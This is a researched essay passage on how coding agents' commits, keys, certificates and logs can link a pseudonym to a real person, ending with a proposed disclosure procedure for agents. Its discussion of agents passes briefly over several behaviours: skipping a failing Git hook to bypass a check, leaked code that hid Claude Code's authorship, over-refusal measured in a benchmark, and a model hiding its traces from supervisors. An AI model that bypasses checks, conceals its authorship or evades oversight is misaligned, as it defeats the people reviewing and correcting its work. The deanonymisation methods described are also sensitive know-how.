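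No-reply addresses also make contributors harder to reach. *Reconsidering github "noreply" emails in author/signed-off-by* (Niilola, 2023) quotes Sam James telling other developers of Gentoo, a version of Linux, that such an address seemed unsuitable because nobody can use it to contact the author.

Since 2017, GitHub has offered to block pushes that expose a private email address. GitHub's *Blocking command line pushes that expose your personal email address* says it checks the author address on the most recent commit, and only against private addresses on the user's own account. If an agent pushes ten commits and corrects the address only in the last, GitHub doesn't block the other nine. Ines could add her personal address to greywren's account to get the protection, but GitHub would then have a record that links the two.

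A tool can also put the address in a part of the commit that the block doesn't check. leighmcculloch reported in *Exposes private email address from GitHub* that an early version of gitsign, which signs commits through Sigstore, put a private address into a commit even though both of GitHub's email protections were on. GitHub had supplied the address when the user logged in. Gitsign's developers agreed that a no-reply address or username would be better.

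A check on the user's own machine can cover these gaps. Before each commit, Git can run a small program (a hook) that rejects any author or committer address except greywren's. Listing the allowed address is safer than listing forbidden ones, because a file in greywren's project that forbids ines@talvik.example would reveal the connection if the agent committed it. A second hook can check everything about to be pushed, including signatures and messages.

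Git doesn't copy hooks when someone downloads a project, and it has an option to skip them, which an agent may use to get past a failing check. A hook on the laptop also doesn't run on a vendor's servers. In *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, Cursor's staff suggested changing the author of a cloud agent's commits when merging them. That changes the author in the main history, but the pull request on GitHub normally still shows the original commits.

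### Agents with their own accounts and environments

Poehnelt's guide sets up a separate GitHub account, key and email address for the agent, which passes these to Git with each command. The user's normal settings don't change, and the new account has access only to the projects that need it. Poehnelt mainly wants to distinguish agents' commits from people's, but the same arrangement would keep Ines's address and key out of greywren's project. However, the agent has to follow a written instruction every time, and if it forgets once, Git uses the laptop's defaults. The key also has no passphrase, so that the agent can work unattended, which means anyone who copies the key file can use it.

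With an isolated environment, the agent doesn't have to remember to keep identities separate. A container or virtual machine that has never held Ines's home folder, keys or saved logins has nothing of Talvik's to leak. It also prevents the revealing file paths and shared image layers described earlier. Poehnelt calls this the "proper" approach but suggests that it takes more time than most people have.

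Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that restricts which files and websites its shell commands can reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but it can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and runs the commands without it. By default, the agent can also ask to run a command outside the sandbox. Users can change both behaviours.

Even a working sandbox may leave the Git settings file readable, because users have to list the paths they want to hide. The sandbox does block the local connection that programs use to reach ssh-agent. But a user who wants the coding agent to download code over SSH may allow that connection, and the coding agent can then use every key again.

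Isolation doesn't hide the network address or the account with the agent's vendor. It also can't correct an identity that the vendor supplies, as happens with Cursor's cloud agents.

The settings that remove an agent's credit line are simpler but easy to misread. Claude Code has one for commits and another for pull requests, so someone who blanks only the commit setting will still publish the credit in pull requests. The project's shared settings file normally goes into the repository, so putting the setting there reveals that the project uses Claude Code.

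### How separate identities come back together

An OpenPGP public key contains its creation time, to the second. Suppose Ines asks an agent for two signing keys, one for greywren and one for work, and it makes both in the same minute. If half a million people had published keys at an even rate over the past five years (2.6 million minutes), there would be an average of 0.19 keys per minute, so an observer who noticed the pair would have good reason to suspect a single owner. SSH public keys don't have this problem because they contain no date.

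Account creation times can also link identities. Suppose 70 people open GitHub accounts in a typical minute, and an agent opens a bot account for each of Ines's identities within the same minute, giving each a name that ends in "-bot". An observer who knows the first bot has only about 70 candidates for the second, and can narrow them further by name because few of the others will end in "-bot".

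Companies' records can still link keys that have nothing in common. If Ines registers both on one GitHub account, GitHub publishes them together, so anyone who tests greywren's server with that account's keys will try both. If she registers each on a different account but always connects from home, GitHub can see that both accounts use the same network address. The hosting company may have the same card number for both of her servers. An angry forum user can't normally see these private records, but police can demand them, as the FBI did from Stack Overflow in the Silk Road case.

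A separate bot account may replace one stable identifier with another. Poehnelt's example name, "yourname-bot", would identify the owner immediately. A neutral name doesn't help if the same bot works for both identities. Suppose "quietheron-bot" commits to greywren's program and to a project under Ines's real name. Anyone who visits the bot's GitHub profile can see both projects in its public activity. Each identity therefore needs its own bot, created at a different time, which gives Ines twice as many accounts to keep apart.

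### The case for knowing who made a change

Removing an agent's credit line does little for Ines's privacy, because so many people use the same agents, and it takes away information that other people use. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a change can look for the mistakes agents tend to make. An employer can use the line to find out which changes came from a faulty agent. Researchers have relied on these lines to estimate how widely developers use agents, and detectors that judge by style aren't a reliable substitute.

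The issue became public in March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the leak included code to remove references to Claude Code from work in public repositories. This is odd, because Claude Code's documented default is to add a credit line. Alex Kim, a developer who analysed the leak, thought it reasonable to hide internal codenames, but said having an AI "actively pretend to be human" was different.

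Knowing which *person* is responsible matters more when something goes wrong. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) argues that monitoring, reputation and preventive controls are all useful, but that none of them gives a fraud victim anyone to sue. For that, the agent's action must be reliably traceable to a specific legal person. Even then, that person may be a front for someone else.

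Software signing has also moved toward identifying the signer. *Establishing Provenance Before Coding* (2024) argues that tracing each signature to a verified account, as Sigstore allows, strengthens security and trust. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) reports that Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its release in 2021, and that the main registries for Python, Java and JavaScript packages have adopted it.

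Asking developers to identify themselves can make software less secure. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) reports that proposals to add Sigstore signing to the Ruby and Rust package registries stalled partly because developers didn't want to publish their email addresses. A developer who refuses to sign gives users less assurance than one who signs under a pseudonym. The paper also says a published address could be used to harass maintainers or try to manipulate them.

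Much of this conflict comes from giving everyone the same information. People who install greywren's program need to know that the new release comes from whoever made the last one. A reviewer may need to know that an agent wrote the release. Probably only a court would need Ines's legal name, and only rarely.

### Signed requests and agent IDs

Website operators also want to know which agents are visiting. Today they rely on network addresses, which can be hard to tie to one service, and on the User-Agent label, which anyone can fake. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. The agent signs each request and includes a web address where it publishes its public keys. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature and from then on can recognise the agent by that address. Operators can use this to limit an agent's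 traffic or to catch an impostor.

The web address is a linkable identifier by design. Meunier and Major say that the protocol reduces anonymity and isn't suitable for agents that aren't meant to identify themselves. They advise against tying a key to an individual and recommend letting agents change keys. But changing keys doesn't stop a site from linking visits, because the web address stays the same.

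The effect on Ines depends on whose address it is. If her agent's vendor signs every customer's requests with the same address, the address identifies her only as one of that vendor's customers. If she runs her own agent and publishes its keys at talvik.example, she reveals her surname to every site it visits. Cloudflare, a network company whose engineer co-wrote the draft, opposes using the mechanism to identify a platform's individual users, which its *Anonymous credentials* (2025) calls "an unacceptable privacy risk".

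An IETF working group has adopted the draft, whose current version is dated 1 September 2026, but it isn't yet a standard. Signing is optional under the draft, which warns against treating a missing signature as evidence that a visitor is hiding something. Sites may still treat unsigned agents worse, and if most did, agents would have little choice but to sign.

Other proposals would give agents identities that work in many places. *AI Identity* (2026) describes several built on digital credentials that an agent keeps and presents when asked, including one specification that its developers donated to an industry foundation in March. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives an agent X a partial identity in each domain *d* where it works, such as finance or supply chains, and defines its total identity as their union:

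identity(X) = ⋃ { (*d*, partial identity of X in *d*) }

The agent would disclose only the part of a person's total identity that a situation requires. But for someone with two lives online, the total identity is the same merged cluster of records that exposed Ines, and anyone who can assemble it can deanonymize that person. Merrill and colleagues point out a related weakness in verifiable credentials, one of the standards behind these proposals. A long-term pseudonym hides a name, but anyone who sees it twice knows that the same person was involved.

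China's national system, as He and colleagues describe it, divides the information between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security holds people's real identities, and the State Information Center holds the records linking each agent to a pseudonymous reference, so neither can tell on its own who runs which agent. Websites receive neither set of information, and a legal authority can identify someone only by compelling both agencies to disclose what they hold.

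The paper, two of whose authors work for bodies that run the system, acknowledges that no mathematical barrier stops a state that compels both agencies from identifying an agent's owner. It also acknowledges that, within a single service, the agent's identifier links all the calls that require proof of identity. This design would protect Ines from people on a forum, but it would not protect an activist from a hostile government. The paper was written before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026 and contains no measurements from real use.

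### Proof without a public name

Speranza, the system that Merrill and colleagues built, lets a developer prove that they may publish a package without showing the public who they are. It uses commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. If *m* is a number that stands for Ines's email address and *r* is a random number, a commitment to *m* is

*c* = *gᵐhʳ*

where *g* and *h* are fixed public values in a mathematical group. Nobody can recover *m* from *c*, and Ines can't later claim that *c* contained a different address.

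The package registry publishes one commitment, *c*₁, to the address of greywren's maintainer. When Ines signs a release, a certificate authority checks her login and issues a certificate with a second commitment, *c*₂, made with a different random number. If both contain the same address, dividing one by the other cancels *m*:

*c*₁ / *c*₂ = *h*^(*r*₁ − *r*₂)

Ines can then prove that she knows *r*₁ − *r*₂ without revealing it, which she could not do if the addresses differed. Users learn that the authorised person signed the release but learn nothing about who that person is.

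Making or checking a signature takes well under a millisecond longer. Users can tell that the same maintainer signed two releases of one package, but not that this person also signs another package. The registry and the certificate authority still know the address. Ines could also no longer search the public log for certificates that someone else had obtained in her name, as she can with Sigstore.

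Speranza is a proof of concept. Until something like it is available, Ines can get much of the same benefit by using an ordinary signing key only for greywren, as long as she never loses the key.

Anonymous credentials do a similar job for web requests. The simplest kind, already an IETF standard under the name Privacy Pass, relies on blind signatures. In simplified form, with RSA, the client picks a random number *k* and a second one, *r*, to disguise it. It sends the issuer *k·rᵉ*, where *e* is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer signs by raising this to its private exponent *d*:

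(*k·rᵉ*)*ᵈ* = *kᵈ·r*

The client divides by *r* to get *kᵈ*, a valid signature on a number the issuer never received. It can then show *k* and the signature to a website, which checks that nobody has used that *k* before. The signature shows that the issuer approved the client, but the website and the issuer can't tell which client it was, even if they compare records.

Cloudflare explains why these tokens don't suit agents very well. Each one takes about half a kilobyte of data, or 500 KB for a thousand requests. A client that used one token at two sites would let them link its visits. And a site that discovers an abusive client can't cancel that client's remaining tokens. Newer designs give the client one credential that it can use many times without making those uses linkable.

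One such design, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, allowed many requests at once, but the working group abandoned it on 22 July 2026. According to the IETF's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026), the group could not develop an attractive version with post-quantum unlinkability. Without that property, someone could save today's requests and link them later with a quantum computer, which is a serious weakness when a record can become revealing years later. Another design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, works more like a prepaid card whose balance the site updates after each use. Schlesinger and Meunier's draft *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens* (2026) specifies the design, and Cloudflare's *ACT Demo* lets people try it.

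*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. An organisation called an anchor checks an agent's operator, for instance by confirming that it is a registered company. A website then learns only which anchor vouched for the agent. The site can limit each agent's requests, but it can't block a particular agent by name or audit what one agent did across several visits. Web Bot Auth allows such blocking and auditing, so a site has to choose between the two approaches or use each for different visitors.

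The designs are still changing quickly. The April version of Rescorla and Barnes's proposal relied on the credentials that the working group later abandoned. The July version uses MoLE, a newer system from engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare. *MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) describes how it can hide even which anchor vouched for a client. MoLE has an IETF mailing list but no working group, and Rescorla and Barnes warn that their proposal has had little security analysis.

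Anonymity also depends on how many agents an anchor vouches for. If an anchor has three customers, a site that knows which anchor vouched for a visitor can narrow the visitor down to those three. A dishonest site that acts as its own anchor could issue each customer's credential under a different key to recognise them. The credential also covers only the login. If Ines's agent visits a site for greywren at nine and for Talvik at ten, both times from her home connection, the site can link the visits by their network address.

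## How a coding agent should weigh disclosures that add up

A defence helps only if somebody thinks of it before the trace becomes public, and often only the agent is looking at that point. Ines's agent would have passed the usual checks because it leaked no password, stayed within its permissions and finished the job. The harm came from combining its traces with records it had never seen, such as the allotment club's contact page.

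Small risks also accumulate. Suppose an agent publishes something for greywren 200 times a year, and each publication has a 0.5% chance of creating a link to Talvik. A reviewer who checked one publication at random would almost always find nothing wrong. But if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one link within the year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%, and one link is enough to merge the two clusters of records.

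An agent could in principle keep a running total of what it has disclosed, but the privacy budget used in differential privacy doesn't suit exact identifiers such as keys and email addresses. Differential privacy is a technique for publishing statistics about groups of people. Lahjouji and Colaco explain that it limits how much any one person's record can affect the published result, and that the privacy lost in successive releases adds up in a known way. A data owner can therefore set a budget for the total loss and stop publishing when it runs out. The technique relies on adding random noise, which would make a key or an email address useless. A single match on an exact identifier can also reveal everything at once, instead of using up the budget gradually.

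The agent would also need to know what earlier sessions had published. It could learn this from a full list of the traces under each of Ines's names, but that list would link the names more clearly than any trace on it.

### What the experiments tested

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, call this kind of problem compositional privacy leakage. They define it as sensitive information that emerges only when someone combines answers from several AI agents, each of which looks harmless alone. In their example, one agent holds customers' names, another their purchases and a third their insurance claims. By questioning all three, an attacker learns that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring his heart at home. More formally, the sensitive fact is

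*s*\* = *g*(*S*)

where *S* is everything the attacker knows, including background knowledge and the agents' answers, and *g* is the reasoning that connects it all. No single agent's data contains *s*\*, so an agent can't find it by scanning what it is about to reveal.

Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios covering both sensitive combinations and harmless ones that a legitimate user might need, such as spotting duplicate insurance claims. They gave the attacker a correct plan of whom to question and what to ask, so the leakage rates are close to a worst case.

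They then compared ways for the agents to decide whether to answer. The simplest was for each agent to reason step by step about its own data. In the "theory of mind" defence, an agent also estimated what the questioner already knew and could work out from the answer. In the collaborative defence, the agents pooled their records of past questions and answers and then voted, and a single vote was enough to block a reply. Each cell below gives the share of sensitive combinations that the agents blocked, followed by the share of harmless ones that succeeded:

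| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Collaborative voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

The first row is worse than it looks because two of the models failed on harmless combinations as often as they blocked sensitive ones. The rate was 31.1% for Qwen3-32B and 34.1% for Gemini. Neither model showed any sign of telling the two kinds apart, and many of their "blocks" may have been ordinary mistakes. GPT-5 did distinguish them to some extent.

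GPT-5 improved a lot when it also had a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions, blocking 92.1% of the sensitive combinations with no loss on the harmless ones. The same information did not help Qwen3-32B, which blocked 29.8%. So a record of earlier disclosures helps only if the model is good enough to use it. These models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Even the best arrangement, Gemini with collaborative voting, handled both the sensitive and harmless versions of a scenario correctly in only 61.8% of pairs.

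The theory-of-mind and collaborative defences both relied on a list of combinations to protect, but nobody had told Ines's agent that greywren and Talvik must not be linked. The agent also had no questioner whose motives it could assess, because the person who misuses a commit may not read it for years.

Ko and colleagues tested a simpler safeguard on InferLink, their benchmark of paired tables with one person in common. They added a standing instruction that told the agent not to use shared attributes to match records across the tables. It also told the agent to refuse requests to identify a particular person and to offer overall statistics instead. The table shows averages before and after they added it:

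| User's request | Model | Shared person identified | Task score (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless analysis | o4-mini | 40% → 5% | 0.82 → 0.75 |
| Harmless analysis | GPT-5 | 13% → 0% | 0.87 → 0.77 |
| Harmless analysis | Claude 4.5 | 77% → 7% | 0.97 → 0.92 |
| Find a named person | o4-mini | 72% → 20% | 0.77 → 0.60 |
| Find a named person | GPT-5 | 85% → 2% | 0.87 → 0.82 |
| Find a named person | Claude 4.5 | 98% → 3% | 0.99 → 0.45 |

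For harmless requests, a few sentences of instruction removed most of the linkage with a modest loss of usefulness. Claude 4.5's score dropped sharply when users asked for a named person. Ko and colleagues attribute this drop to excessive refusal, because the instruction also stopped legitimate work with both tables. GPT-5 avoided nearly all the linkage and still did most of the work, so the loss of usefulness depends heavily on the model.

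This instruction governs how an agent reads records. It might stop an agent from merging greywren's and Talvik's entries in a contributor list, but it doesn't affect which SSH key the agent uses. InferLink's rules also exclude tables that share an email address, a hashed email address or any other direct identifier, so the benchmark leaves out the kind of trace that exposed Ines.

Other benchmarks have similar gaps. Lahjouji and Colaco compare thirteen, including PrivacyLens, which tests whether an agent's actions respect social norms about sharing information, and AgentDAM, which tests whether a web agent uses only the private data its task needs. They find that each mainly tests one kind of data store or channel, and so misses, in their example, a value that an agent reads from a database, writes to its memory and later forwards to another agent. As they describe them, none of the thirteen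 measures whether an agent's keys, commits or certificates connect two identities. An agent could do well on AgentDAM and still treat Ines's key and email address as data the task needed.

A suitable test would be fairly easy to build. Researchers could set up a machine with two invented identities, give an agent ordinary jobs under one of them, and count the links between the two identities in everything it publishes. They would also need to count failed jobs and unnecessary questions, because an agent could avoid creating links by publishing nothing.

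### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Both companies publish long descriptions of how their models should behave. Anthropic uses its own, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), to train Claude. According to Anthropic's *Model training notice*, the constitution includes individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance among the values Claude may need to weigh. Before Claude can weigh privacy against other values, it has to recognise that a key fingerprint is relevant to privacy.

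Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect preferences that users might not think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. Ines's wish for a separate email address is one such preference. She didn't mention it because she thought setting the author name was enough. They want Claude to point out other bugs it notices while fixing one, but not necessarily to fix them. An agent could likewise tell Ines about a mismatched email address instead of silently changing it.

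OpenAI released a new edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement for situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm in the new edition includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. Under the new edition, models should also consider the circumstances of the people affected. An agent that knows how Git works can foresee that strangers will read the address in a commit. It could also know that people often use one address in several places, even though it can't foresee the club page.

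OpenAI addresses side effects more directly in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which came out before the new edition and says agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects". The email address in a commit is one such detail, and the link it creates is a side effect. In an earlier edition, OpenAI (2025) also told models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions when appropriate. That edition is out of date, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the new one and found them similar in philosophy and in practice.

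OpenAI's guidance on side effects describes the problem with a commit better than Anthropic's guidance on unspoken preferences does, but Anthropic's gives a better reason to do something about it. Neither explains when a value that is harmless alone becomes risky combined with others. Ines's case is difficult because each step looks fine on its own. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

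The new Spec also covers how models should use memories, earlier conversations and information from tools, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). An agent that remembers Ines's work as Talvik might notice a conflict, or it might carry Talvik's details into greywren's project. But KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and Askell and colleagues give a similar warning about Claude.

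### A procedure for the agent

The following procedure is a synthesis of these documents, the experiments and the known ways in which traces leak. Nobody has tested it. Before an agent publishes something or connects to a new service, it should ask six questions:

1. Who will see the trace? A hosting company's staff and the whole internet are very different audiences, and under contextual integrity a new recipient can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. The agent should include people who can find out indirectly, such as outsiders who test keys against a server.
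2. How long will it last? A key is easy to remove from a server, while a published commit or a logged certificate is effectively permanent.
3. What can someone match it with? The agent should judge this from the type of value, since a key identifies its owner far more precisely than a time zone. The agent shouldn't search the web for both of Ines's names to find out, because the search would itself create a record that connects them.
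4. Who could be hurt? This includes colleagues, clients and strangers as well as the user. Askell and colleagues distinguish the people whose instructions Claude should follow from others whose interests it should still consider.
5. Would an equally good action leave less? An action is equally good if the user gets the same result, can still maintain it and meets the same obligations. Lahjouji and Colaco describe a similar order of priorities for database queries, in which an analyst fixes how accurate the answer must be and the system then gives up as little privacy as possible.
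6. Should the user decide? The agent should ask if a public, permanent trace might connect identities that the user keeps apart, and every way to avoid it costs something the user may care about.

The agent should first look for an equally good alternative, which it can use without knowing anything about the user's other identities. The other questions matter most when every alternative has a drawback.

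An agent can also look for signs that a user keeps identities separate, without knowing who the user is, by comparing the values it is about to publish. Examples of a mismatch are an author called greywren with an address at talvik.example, and a certificate that lists both the download page for a phone-security program and a site with a family's photographs. The agent had all of these values when it prepared Ines's release.

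### Four decisions in Ines's release

When the agent chose a key for the new server, it could have made a new key pair, without needing to ask Ines, and told SSH to offer only that key to this server. This would have been an equally good choice as long as she didn't lose the key when she replaced her laptop, so the agent should have told her where it was and reminded her to back it up.

The commit's email address is harder to decide on. It is public and permanent, and it clashes with the author name, but the agent can't be sure what Ines wants instead. She may want a no-reply address, or one where people can report security problems. The agent should make the commit on her laptop, tell her that the project has its own author name but uses her general email address, and wait for her to choose an address before pushing. It can then save her choice in the project's settings to avoid asking again.

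The wording of that question matters because others may be able to read the session, including the agent's reasoning. If the agent writes "greywren appears to be Ines Talvik" while trying to protect her, it could reveal the link to them. It can instead point out that a name and an address don't match without repeating either.

The agent can get separate certificates for the download page and the family site without asking Ines. This takes one more request now and one more automatic renewal every few months, which she probably wouldn't notice.

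Suppose an upload then fails and the agent wants to post a log to another project's public issue page. It can cut the log to the relevant lines and replace the login name, computer name and key fingerprints with labels. If each item keeps the same label throughout, such as "key 1", the maintainers can still follow what happened. But sometimes a detail it removes caused the fault. For example, a program might fail only when the path to the home folder contains a certain character. The agent should then try to reproduce the fault under an invented name. If that doesn't work, it should show Ines the exact text and let her decide whether to post it, send it privately or do without help.

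### Objections

An agent that asked about every trace would be exhausting, and its users would soon approve everything without reading. Askell and colleagues consider excessive caution as real a risk as harm. Suppose 1 user in 200 keeps a separate identity and each question takes 30 seconds. If the agent asks everyone, users spend 100 minutes for each person it might help. Suppose also that 60% of users with a separate identity set a different author name for a project, and only 1% of other users do. About 23% of users with such a setting then have a separate identity, so asking only them takes about two minutes for each person it might help. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an agent should wait for a sign that a user keeps a separate identity before asking.

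An agent that works overnight, when nobody is there to answer, can finish the release, leave the commit unpushed and ask in the morning. If the release fixes a dangerous flaw, Ines may resent the delay and wish she had settled the question in advance.

Many developers want others to link their work, and they would be right to complain if an agent hid it. A commit under an unfamiliar email address might not count toward someone's public record, which could matter when they apply for a job. The procedure mostly avoids this problem because developers get credit through names and addresses, and rarely through keys, certificates or folder names. If the author's name and address agree, the agent should leave them alone. It also shouldn't interfere when a user wants both names on a project, because users should decide how to present their own work.

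A more serious objection, and a partly correct one, is that the agent doesn't know enough to weigh anything. It has never seen the club page and can't tell whether greywren has someone to fear, such as an angry ex-husband. If Ines had given greywren a separate address years ago and once used it to sell a bicycle under her own name, the commit would look consistent and no procedure would catch the link. But the agent can use a new key without finding the matching record. It only needs to know that keys can match and that making a new one takes almost no effort. For the email address, it can notice the mismatch and leave the rest to Ines, who knows about the club.

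A user may also owe someone the information. An employer may require staff to sign their commits, a project may ask contributors for their legal names, and a contract may require an audit trail. The agent should treat such a duty as part of the job, so an action that breaks it doesn't count as equally good. The agent can still limit who sees the information. If an employer needs to know which employee made a change, an internal record may be enough. If a project requires legal names in public, the agent should tell Ines before she contributes as greywren, and it shouldn't invent a name to satisfy the rule.

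These duties also limit what the agent may hide about its own actions. A model that learns to leave few traces could become harder to supervise. KIberblick reports that the new Model Spec tells models to make errors and risks visible and not to evade monitoring or correction. Askell and colleagues put human oversight ahead of Claude's other priorities. The agent should therefore minimise what strangers can learn about the user, but leave intact the logs that let the user or the responsible company check its work. If those logs would reveal too much to outsiders, the remedy is to restrict who can read them.

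Finally, someone might use the procedure to hide wrongdoing. A person could ask for two identities so they can approve their own changes in a project that requires an independent reviewer. The agent should refuse, because the other maintainers rely on the reviewer being a different person. It should also refuse to delete the logs of a break-in or put a stranger's name on a malicious commit. These requests differ from asking for a separate key for a pseudonymous project because the user wants to destroy evidence or deceive someone about a fact they are entitled to rely on.

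The agent won't catch every criminal by making this distinction. Someone who plans to sell stolen data can ask for a new server with its own key, and the request will look the same as Ines's. The agent can refuse once it learns what the server is for, but it can't infer much from the request for a separate key. If it treated that request as suspicious, it would mostly inconvenience people like Ines, since a criminal could make the key by hand. The procedure would still protect some careless criminals, which would make investigators' work harder.

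### Fixed defaults or judgement

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. But they see a case for clear rules when mistakes are severe, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would encourage manipulation. All three apply to some of Ines's traces. She can't take back a published link, the models in the experiments often failed to recognise dangerous combinations, and a stranger could try to get greywren's login name by reporting a bug and asking for the full log.

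Fixed defaults therefore suit decisions where the safer option has very little downside. A coding agent could make a new key for each new server, offer only that key, and request a separate certificate for each unrelated site. Users who prefer a shared key, such as a team that manages 50 servers together, could change the setting. Choosing an email address or deciding what to include in a log takes more judgement, because the right answer depends on what the user wants and what the maintainers need. Even then, the agent can follow a rule about when to stop and think, for instance whenever an author's name and address don't match.

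The makers of an agent can build these defaults into the harness instead of training the model to follow them. Askell and colleagues worry that teaching a model a narrow, unexplained rule can change its wider character. Their example is a model that must always recommend professional help and comes to care more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. A model trained always to hide identifying details might similarly become evasive about its own work. A program that makes a new key for each server avoids this risk, and it works just as well after hundreds of tasks.

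Lahjouji and Colaco also conclude that controls outside the model are more trustworthy than those that depend on the model behaving well. They particularly recommend information-flow control, the only mechanism in their survey that covers both combined disclosures and inference across sessions. Each piece of data carries a label that stays with it when the agent combines it with other data, and a rule blocks the data from destinations where it doesn't belong. Ines could label her general email address, work key and home folder as Talvik's, and allow only greywren's data into greywren's project. If the agent then tried to post a log containing the path to her home folder, the software would block it.

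However, somebody has to set up the labels and make sure the file that lists them stays private. Labels would also miss a remark about a greenhouse that blew down, because nobody would think to label it in advance. Lahjouji and Colaco rate the technique as still emerging for agents.

Some products already combine fixed rules with judgement. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that each have their own computer. Users can set custom rules for them, and a separate check runs before they act. A coding agent could have a similar check that looks only at what is about to leave the machine and compares it with a list of the names, addresses and keys that greywren may use. A commit hook can do this for email addresses alone.
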